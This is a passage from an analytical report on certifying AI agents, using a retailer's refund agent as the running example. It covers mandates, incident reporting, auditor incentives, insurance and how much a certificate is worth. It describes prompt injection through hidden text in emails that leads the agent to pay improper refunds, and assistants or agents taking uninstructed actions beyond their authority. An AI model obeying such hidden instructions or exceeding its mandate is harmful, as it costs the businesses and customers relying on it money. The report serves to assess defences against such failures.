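| Retailer's login system | A session in the customer's account | The password was correct | What the customer had allowed |
| Refund agent | A TRACE record | The certified software ran under the approved policy | Why the model decided to pay |
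| Payment tool | A $180 request from the agent's own account | The amount was within the agent's limit | Whether the customer wanted a refund |
| Bank | $180 paid to the customer's card | The money arrived | Who asked for it |

On the retailer's side, the auditor can confirm that a manager approved the $200 limit, the agent had its own account, and the payment was within the limit. On the customer's side, there are at least three possibilities: the customer asked for a refund and changed their mind, the assistant went beyond its instructions, or somebody else had the password. All three would leave identical records. A confirmation link sent by email wouldn't have helped, because the assistant could have clicked it.

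There is no standard for delegated authority between organisations that would let the customer's assistant identify itself as an assistant and prove what the customer allowed it to do. NIST acknowledges that consumer cases are harder because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at credentials that tie agents to their users, but that work is at an early stage. The NCCoE project will at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources, including the customer's assistant.

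*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes one possible format, which Kroehl's company MolTrust already operates. A signed, machine-readable mandate lists what an agent may and may not do, its spending and rate limits, its working hours, an expiry date and an address for checking whether the owner has revoked it. Anything the mandate doesn't allow is forbidden. The kettle customer's mandate could have allowed a replacement and excluded a refund. The refund agent would then have had a reason to refuse, and the auditor could have checked the payment against the mandate.

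The format doesn't ensure that the limits are sensible, though. Kroehl's sample mandate allows transactions of up to 250,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and 20 transactions an hour between 8:00 and 20:00. Like the refund agent, it has no daily limit, so at face value it allows up to $60 million a day.

### Incident reports that could test the levels

Nobody knows whether agents with higher maturity levels cause fewer losses, and finding out requires incident reports that assessors can compare. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA make a start by defining a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unauthorised financial transactions can qualify. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident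 but didn't become one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If the refund agent starts paying ineligible claims without such direction, that can be a control incident. If it pays because of a hidden line in an email, the action is considered instructed under the definition, so the injection doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident, although the retailer loses the same $200. The distinction is useful to engineers because they would repair the two problems differently, but a register that collected only control incidents would miss the attacks that certificates for the refund agent are mostly about. The retailer also has to know the cause of the loss before it can classify it, and it may not have kept the email that would show it.

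NIST seems to plan for both kinds. *AI Incident Management*, the slides from a NIST workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, proposes one workstream on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. The October practices also leave severity scores for later.

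Testing a maturity model would require each incident report to give the agent's release, its model version, the level it held at the time, the cause and the loss. Researchers would also need to know how many agents at each level had no incident, and how many emails they handled. Suppose 4% of level 2 agents and 2% of level 3 agents have a serious incident each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need a year of data on about 1,140 agents at each level, so a few dozen press stories would not be enough.

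Even a large register could mislead, because companies with good logs find more of their bad refunds. A better-run company may therefore report more incidents than one with poor logs. Reports should state how the company discovered the problem, and researchers should give more weight to losses that outsiders can see, such as disputed card payments.

### Whether to certify before the standards exist

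One reason to wait is that once customers' contracts require a particular control, suppliers keep it even after better ones appear. Human approval is a likely example. Approval fatigue weakens it, and NIST notes that standards for this problem may not exist. A certificate that required a person to approve every refund could look strict but make the shop's employees less careful.

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST says the proof supports a security model in which companies continuously monitor and update their systems. Under that model, a fixed list of safeguards is a poor basis for a certificate that lasts a year. Buyers are also likely to treat certificates with similar wording as equivalent, and a supplier that has already paid for an easy certificate has little reason to support a harder standard.

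Starting certification now would give standards bodies the experience they need. A committee can't choose a sensible number of hostile emails for a test without knowing what testers find when they send 100 or 3,000, and the first certifiers are among the few who run such tests regularly. Paying customers also give suppliers a reason to fix their login systems and logs before any law requires it. The law firm Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early because they may help shape practical standards before these affect procurement and supervision. That is good advice for each institution, but it also means the first certifiers' methods could become the standard whether or not they are the best.

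Starting certification now is better than waiting if certificates expire quickly and certifiers publish what they learn. AIUC-1 nearly meets the first condition, with quarterly tests and revisions. But certifiers mostly publish how many tests they ran, without the success rates or methods that a standards committee would need. If that continues, early certification will create demand for certificates without producing much evidence for improving them. Certifiers could change this on their own by publishing anonymised results for each kind of attack, along with the number of attempts and the model versions.

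### What is needed first

1. **Shared definitions and a standard scope statement.** Every other standard refers to "the agent", and agreeing on the word is cheap compared with the rest. NIST's draft taxonomy already covers much of the vocabulary for attacks.
2. **A test method for prompt injection.** The retailer most wants to know how often an email can trick the agent, and official work on this is the least advanced. It depends only on the definitions, so it needn't wait for the identity standards.
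3. **A minimal incident report.** Comparing levels with outcomes takes at least a year of data, so collection should start early, even with a short form that leaves some causes as "unknown".
4. **Identity and delegated authority.** Most of the technical parts exist for agents within one company. The work between companies will take longer, and it becomes urgent as more customers send assistants to deal with the retailer's agent.
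5. **Runtime records.** TRACE is already usable in part, but a signed record is worth much more once it can include a verified identity and a mandate. Better records will also fill in the unknown causes in the incident reports.
6. **A compulsory list of controls.** Drafts and baselines are available, so suppliers have enough guidance for now. Test results and incident data should decide which controls become compulsory, because otherwise the list will contain whatever seemed reasonable in 2026.

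## Judging what a certificate is worth

The shop normally pays to have its refund agent assessed, and the retailer who relies on the result can't repeat the tests. A precise scope and a tough test method help only if the assessors are willing to fail a paying customer. The retailer should therefore find out what each party gains if the agent passes.

### Who pays, tests, decides and accredits

| Role | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
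|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | AIUC | ISO and IEC | AICPA writes the criteria, and the company chooses its controls |
| Helps the company prepare | AIUC's team | Anyone except the certifier | Often a software supplier |
| Attacks the agent | AIUC | Nobody has to | Nobody has to |
| Audits the controls | A firm the vendor chooses | A certifier the company chooses | An accounting firm the company chooses |
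| Decides | AIUC | The certifier | The accounting firm |
| Approves the assessors | AIUC | An accreditation body such as ANAB, if the certifier seeks accreditation | State boards license accountants, and other accountants review their work |
| Offers insurance on the result | AIUC, with an insurance carrier | Nobody | Nobody |
| Pays for the assessment | The vendor | The company | The company |

The assessed company pays in all three schemes. AIUC-1 is unusual because one company, AIUC, fills most of the other roles. In KPMG's announcement, AIUC describes its business as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents.

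The auditors are more independent than AIUC. Schellman states that it only assesses and does not advise, and according to a service listing on AWS's marketplace, the impartiality rules bar AIUC-1 auditors from helping clients prepare. That rule doesn't seem to bind AIUC. Sigman says AIUC's team helps clients close gaps before AIUC tests their agents. If the team tells the shop that a filter and a $200 cap are enough, and AIUC's testers then get past both, AIUC has to fail a design it recommended. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to assess designs they recommended.

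Accreditation follows the same pattern, because AIUC accredits its own auditors. To become an AIUC-1 auditor, a firm has to complete a witness audit, in which an assessor watches it carry out a real audit. Sensiba announced its provisional accreditation while its witness audit was still under way. It is also accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, but by ANAB, which neither wrote that standard nor sells insurance based on it. AIUC has a reasonable excuse, since outside accreditation takes time to arrange. ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, the year after the standard came out, and a start-up with a new standard could hardly have waited that long. But the excuse gets weaker every year, and AIUC could ask an accreditation body to assess its certification work under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers.

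The choice of auditors is also growing. The marketplace listing showed one accredited firm in February 2026, while Sensiba's announcement lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as well as Sensiba. More firms should lower prices and shorten waits, but vendors can now also look for the most lenient auditor, and only AIUC can stop that.

### Korman's and Zeltser's objections

Zack Korman, a security researcher, argues that this combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites this argument and calls the chain of incentives the most consequential question about the scheme.

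The refund agent illustrates these conflicts. AIUC writes the standard, so it could leave out a requirement that most of its customers would fail, such as a daily limit on refunds. It also runs the tests, so it decides how hard to attack the agent. Withholding the certificate would annoy a customer and probably lose AIUC an insurance sale. Auditors need AIUC's permission to keep auditing, and one who reports too many faults could lose it. No evidence has come to light that AIUC has done any of these things, but a retailer couldn't tell from the certificate whether it had.

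Zeltser also objects that vendors choose their auditors. A firm that spends a week examining the payment tool's code may lose next year's contract to one that spends a day.

Zeltser considers credit rating agencies, which charge the companies they rate, the closest precedent. Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that investors used to pay for ratings. The agencies switched to charging issuers in the late 1960s and early 1970s, largely because investors could use the ratings without paying. The switch also helped agencies assess non-public information.

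Both reasons apply to agents. If one retailer paid $50,000 to have the refund agent tested, its competitors would soon hear the result for free, and the vendor would be reluctant to show its code to a tester it hadn't hired. These are decent reasons for the vendor to pay, but the same arrangement contributed to the inflated credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is reasonable for AIUC, because *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, reports that the company modelled its standard on SOC 2 and Moody's ratings.

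Certificates for AI agents are harder to check against outcomes than bond ratings are. Bond defaults are public, so anyone can see how often highly rated bonds failed, but nobody publishes the losses from certified agents.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC replies that its insurance business keeps it honest, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports the general argument Kvist made when the company launched, that insurance gives everyone a financial reason to reduce risk and that vendors with safer agents could get better terms. Kvist also pointed out that independent bodies run the crash tests on Toyota's cars, rather than Toyota itself.

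The reply would be strongest if AIUC paid the claims itself, but it apparently doesn't. Mindgard, citing media reports that it doesn't name, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and agrees to coverage on behalf of a licensed carrier, which issues the policy and pays the claims. Beazley is one carrier named in this role. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums and may earn another when losses are low. Mindgard sells security testing, so it isn't a neutral source on its market, but TBPN Digest also reports that AIUC relies on traditional insurers for backing.

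Under a hypothetical contract, customers pay $1 million in premiums, and AIUC takes 20% of that plus 10% of whatever remains after claims.

| | Claims of $300,000 | Claims of $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's fixed commission | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| AIUC's share of the remainder | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| AIUC's total | $250,000 | $220,000 |
| Left for the carrier | $450,000 | $180,000 |

When claims double, the carrier loses $270,000 and AIUC loses $30,000. AIUC's actual terms aren't public, so its share of the loss could be larger or smaller. But on these numbers, AIUC could easily earn more from one extra certificate and policy than it would lose from a few bad refunds.

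The main pressure to keep the tests rigorous comes from the insurance carrier. If it keeps paying claims for hijacked agents, it will demand tougher tests or stop backing the policies, and AIUC's insurance business would then be in trouble. This threat is serious but slow, because the carrier needs enough claims to notice a pattern. It also puts no pressure on vendors who buy the certificate without the insurance.

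The comparison with crash tests is of limited help to AIUC because the customers for AIUC-1 certification are the vendors being certified. Insurers, who pay for the crashes, fund the best-known independent crash tests in the United States, and carmakers don't hire the testers.

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company to get one of these policies. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, and TBPN Digest describes the insured risks as data leakage and financial loss from hallucination. Similar wording might not cover a retailer whose refund agent obeys an instruction hidden in white type. The agent would not have hallucinated, so an insurer might well decline the claim.

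### Fast and easy SOC 2 reports

Competition can threaten the credibility of even an established scheme such as SOC 2. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of software suppliers that promise SOC 2 "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most of them aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign the opinion, and some pass their clients to a network of small firms that can. Some of the marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year.

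The software is useful because it can pull settings and logs straight from a client's systems, which is better evidence than a folder of screenshots. The worry is its effect on the accountant's judgement. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, who sits on the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, says of some firms that any five of their reports are identical apart from the client's logo. O'Brien and the others quoted in the article work for firms that compete with the cheap suppliers, so they have an interest in making the complaint, but anyone with five reports from one of these firms can check it.

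If a firm has ten qualified examiners and signs 1,000 reports a year, each examiner has a little over two working days per report. That isn't enough time to plan an examination, test a few dozen controls and write up the exceptions, however good the software is.

In May, the AICPA instructed accountants who review other firms' work to look for SOC 2 engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Such engagements don't meet professional standards. The AICPA warns that reading one file is often not enough, which makes sense because a template looks normal until someone compares it with a second report. Where the risk seems high, reviewers will often compare about five engagements. A firm that fails may have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review its finished work,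 but these measures don't help a retailer who already holds a bad report.

The most prominent alleged case involves Delve, a start-up that sold automated compliance. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing conclusions that auditors merely approved. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises an analysis of leaked reports, which found nearly identical boilerplate, with the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The analysis also found identical auditor's conclusions in all 259 Type 2 reports, including a sentence with a missing word. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, and that several clients have announced a move to competitors.

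Delve's explanation accounts for part of the evidence. Accountants use standard wording for their opinions, so identical conclusions don't by themselves prove that nobody tested the controls. But the explanation doesn't address the allegation that some conclusions were ready before the examination period ended, when nobody could yet know whether the controls would work for all of it. These remain allegations, and the leaked reports alone aren't enough to prove or disprove them.

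Anyone who audits AI agents will face the same pressures, including the firms that deliver the joint product from the AICPA and AIUC. Speed alone doesn't discredit a certificate. Sigman estimates four to eight weeks for AIUC-1, which could be plenty for one agent with three tools but would be much less convincing for a platform with forty agents.

### Other ways to arrange the checking

One alternative is for the state to license certifiers. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield calls the idea "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance". Supporters say that private specialists understand the technology better than legislators do and can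 update their rules faster.

Several US legislatures have taken it up:

- The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. It is not law.
- California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. It failed this session.
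- Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
- Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

Licensing verifiers would fix one weakness of AIUC-1, because an authority with no stake in the fees could revoke a careless verifier's licence. But developers would typically still choose and pay whoever certifies them, which is the weakness AI Frontiers objects to. California's version could have made that problem worse, because a developer that found a lenient verifier would have gained both a certificate and a defence against claims from people its product harmed.

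AI Frontiers would require liability insurance instead. The developer would still pick its insurer and presumably look for a cheap one, but an insurer that underestimates the danger pays for the mistake out of its own capital. AIUC uses a similar argument, but it works better here because the party judging the risk also pays the claims, and careless vendors can't opt out.

Insurance suits the refund agent rather well because its losses are frequent, small and easy to count in dollars, but it suits other risks less well. If 2,000 shops use agents built on the same model, one new attack could hit all of them in the same week, and an insurer that had priced them as separate risks might not have enough money to pay the claims. The most extreme harms feared from frontier models could exceed what any insurer owns, so at some point the threat of losing its capital stops influencing the insurer.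 An insurance mandate also can't work unless the law makes somebody liable. If the shop's contract makes the retailer bear every bad refund, the shop's insurer pays nothing for them and has no reason to prevent them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Unlike the White House Accord, the levels would at least let outsiders see that two audits differ in depth. A retailer could use the same idea for agents, because "audited" on a vendor's website might mean two days of reading documents or a month with full access to the code. The levels don't address who pays the auditor, though, and an auditor who wants next year's contract can be too lenient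 at any level.

The best evidence on what happens when companies don't choose and pay their own auditors comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). It covered 473 plants where outside auditors had to measure pollution. Normally, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

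The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't separate the effect of the central pool from that of the repeat measurements. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a test of a language model. Still, the method could be used for agents without any new law. Vendors could pay a fixed fee to AIUC or a trade body, which would assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat the attacks on one agent in ten.

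### Whether older certificates predicted anything

Good incentives matter because they should produce certificates that predict outcomes. In the refund agent example, certified agents should lose less money to hostile emails than uncertified ones. Researchers have looked for such effects in a few older schemes.

The most discouraging result comes from privacy seals on websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known seal provider, with uncertified sites, using a list of about half a million sites. He identified untrustworthy sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up with fresh email addresses to see how much spam followed and checked downloads for spyware. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

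The seal probably attracted less trustworthy sites rather than making sites worse, since sites with something to hide had more to gain from it and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. Certified sites may also look worse because most are commercial and have more opportunities to misuse an email address, but the difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had stricter checks, were slightly more trustworthy than average. The result therefore applies to lax certification, and AIUC-1, with its adversarial tests, is considerably less lax than TRUSTe was. In 2014, TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

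By contrast, the UK government reports that organisations with the controls covered by its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The scheme covers five basic technical controls, including firewalls, prompt updates and limits on who has access.

That would be a very large effect for five basic controls, and some of it is surely selection. A company that gets Cyber Essentials certification probably also keeps backups and trains its staff. It may also be smaller, or in an industry that attackers target less often. The government's headline gives only the ratio, without the number of policies or any adjustment for such differences, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of who adopted them. It is still plausible that the controls reduce claims, because many attacks rely on software that nobody has updated. Insurance claims are also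 a better measure than survey opinions. An insurer could get much closer to the true effect by comparing policyholders of the same size and industry before and after they certified.

Research on ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, mostly measures outcomes other than security. Podrecca and colleagues, in *Information security and value creation* (2022), studied 143 certified companies listed in the United States and found that certification was associated with better financial performance. Comparing them with similar companies removes some of the selection effect, but a firm may well seek a certificate just as its business starts to grow quickly. More importantly, financial performance doesn't measure security, since a certificate that impressed customers would raise sales even if it stopped no attacks.

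No published study has compared losses from certified and uncertified AI agents, or shown that agents with better test results make fewer bad refunds later. AIUC and its carriers will be the first to have useful data, but if only certified agents can get the insurance, their claims will include no uncertified agents for comparison. They could still check whether agents that barely passed the tests lose more than agents that passed easily. If the agents that barely passed don't lose more, the tests are probably measuring the wrong thing.

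### How far a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Without data, a retailer can still work out what would have to be true for the certificate to help. Suppose there are 1,000 refund agents on the market, and 200 are unsafe, meaning that a hidden instruction works on them too often. The certifier passes 95% of the safe agents and 40% of the unsafe ones. The 40% is plausible because even a careful test can miss an agent that fails only occasionally.

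If every vendor applies, 760 safe agents and 80 unsafe ones get certificates. The probability that a certified agent is unsafe is

80 / (80 + 760) ≈ 9.5%

The certificate cuts the retailer's risk of choosing an unsafe agent from 20% to about 10%. An agent without one is probably unsafe, because 120 of the 160 that failed are.

Next, let unsafe vendors apply twice as often as safe ones, as TRUSTe's customers might lead one to fear. All 200 unsafe agents apply, but only 400 of the 800 safe ones do. The certifier is exactly as strict as before and certifies 80 unsafe agents and 380 safe ones:

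80 / (80 + 380) ≈ 17%

The retailer can now learn almost nothing from the certificate. Lacking one is no longer a bad sign either, since most uncertified agents are safe ones whose vendors never applied. Of the 540 uncertified agents, 22% are unsafe.

The break-even point is the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. If unsafe vendors apply more than 2.4 times as often as safe ones, a certified agent is more likely to be unsafe than one picked at random, which is the pattern Edelman found.

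A certifier could let a vendor that fails try once more with another assessor, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. Unsafe agents would then pass 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and nearly every safe one would pass. Alternatively, the certifier could allow no second tries and use a tougher test that passes only 10% of unsafe agents.

| Chance that a certified agent is unsafe | All vendors apply equally often | Unsafe vendors apply twice as often |
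|---|---|---|
| Original test | 9.5% | 17% |
| Original test with a second try | 14% | 24% |
| Tougher test | 2.6% | 5% |

A tougher test helps the retailer more than anything it could learn about the applicants. An undisclosed second attempt can make the certificate worse than no certificate, so the report should state the number of attempts.

If an unsafe agent costs the retailer $50,000 on average before somebody switches it off, the same figures give an expected loss of $10,000 from a randomly chosen agent. Choosing a certified one reduces that to about $4,800 in the first case and $8,700 in the second, so the certificate is worth roughly $5,200 or $1,300 to this retailer. Either amount could justify paying slightly more for the agent, but not removing the daily limit on refunds.

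Nobody knows whether AIUC-1 mostly attracts careful vendors or weak ones. An unknown vendor with an unreliable product has the most to gain from a certificate, but a careful vendor has less work to do before the audit. So far the customers include large companies with reputations to protect. The mix of vendors could change as certificates get cheaper and more buyers ask for them.

### Questions for the vendor

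A retailer that wants to buy the refund agent could send the shop these questions. The first few are about money and independence, which vendors are less used to discussing than their test scores.

1. **Who chose the assessor, who paid, and what else did you buy from them?** An audit fee is normal. Advice, software and insurance from the same company deserve a follow-up question.
2. **Did anyone who helped you prepare also test the agent or decide on the certificate?** For AIUC-1 the answer may well be yes. The shop should then be able to show which safeguards AIUC suggested and who else has attacked them.
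3. **Who accredited the auditor for this particular standard, and was the accreditation provisional at the time?** ANAB's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover AIUC-1.
4. **Does the certificate name the release, model, tools and data that we would use?** If not, the other answers are about a different agent.
5. **How many attacks through email did the testers try, how many succeeded, and how many times had the agent failed before it passed?** "Thousands of scenarios" doesn't answer any part of this.
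6. **What happened in the latest quarterly test, and what would happen if you failed the next one?** Mindgard notes that AIUC hasn't published a procedure for repairs or a grace period, so the contract should oblige the shop to tell the retailer about a failure within days.
7. **Which firm signed your SOC 2 report, how many does it sign a year, and what did its last peer review find?** The retailer can also lay the report beside one from another supplier. Identical tests for different businesses are a bad sign.
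8. **Which insurer would pay if a hidden instruction caused refunds, up to what amount, and would it pay us or you?** The retailer needs the policy wording, including the exclusions.
9. **How much have your existing customers lost to improper refunds, out of how many emails?** Even one year of honest figures from three customers would be better evidence than most certificates. A shop that has never counted should say so.
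10. **Will you put these answers in the contract?** A vendor that has just described its agent as secure, and then refuses to cover the first $10,000 of bad refunds, has given the retailer a fairly clear idea of how much it trusts its own certificate.
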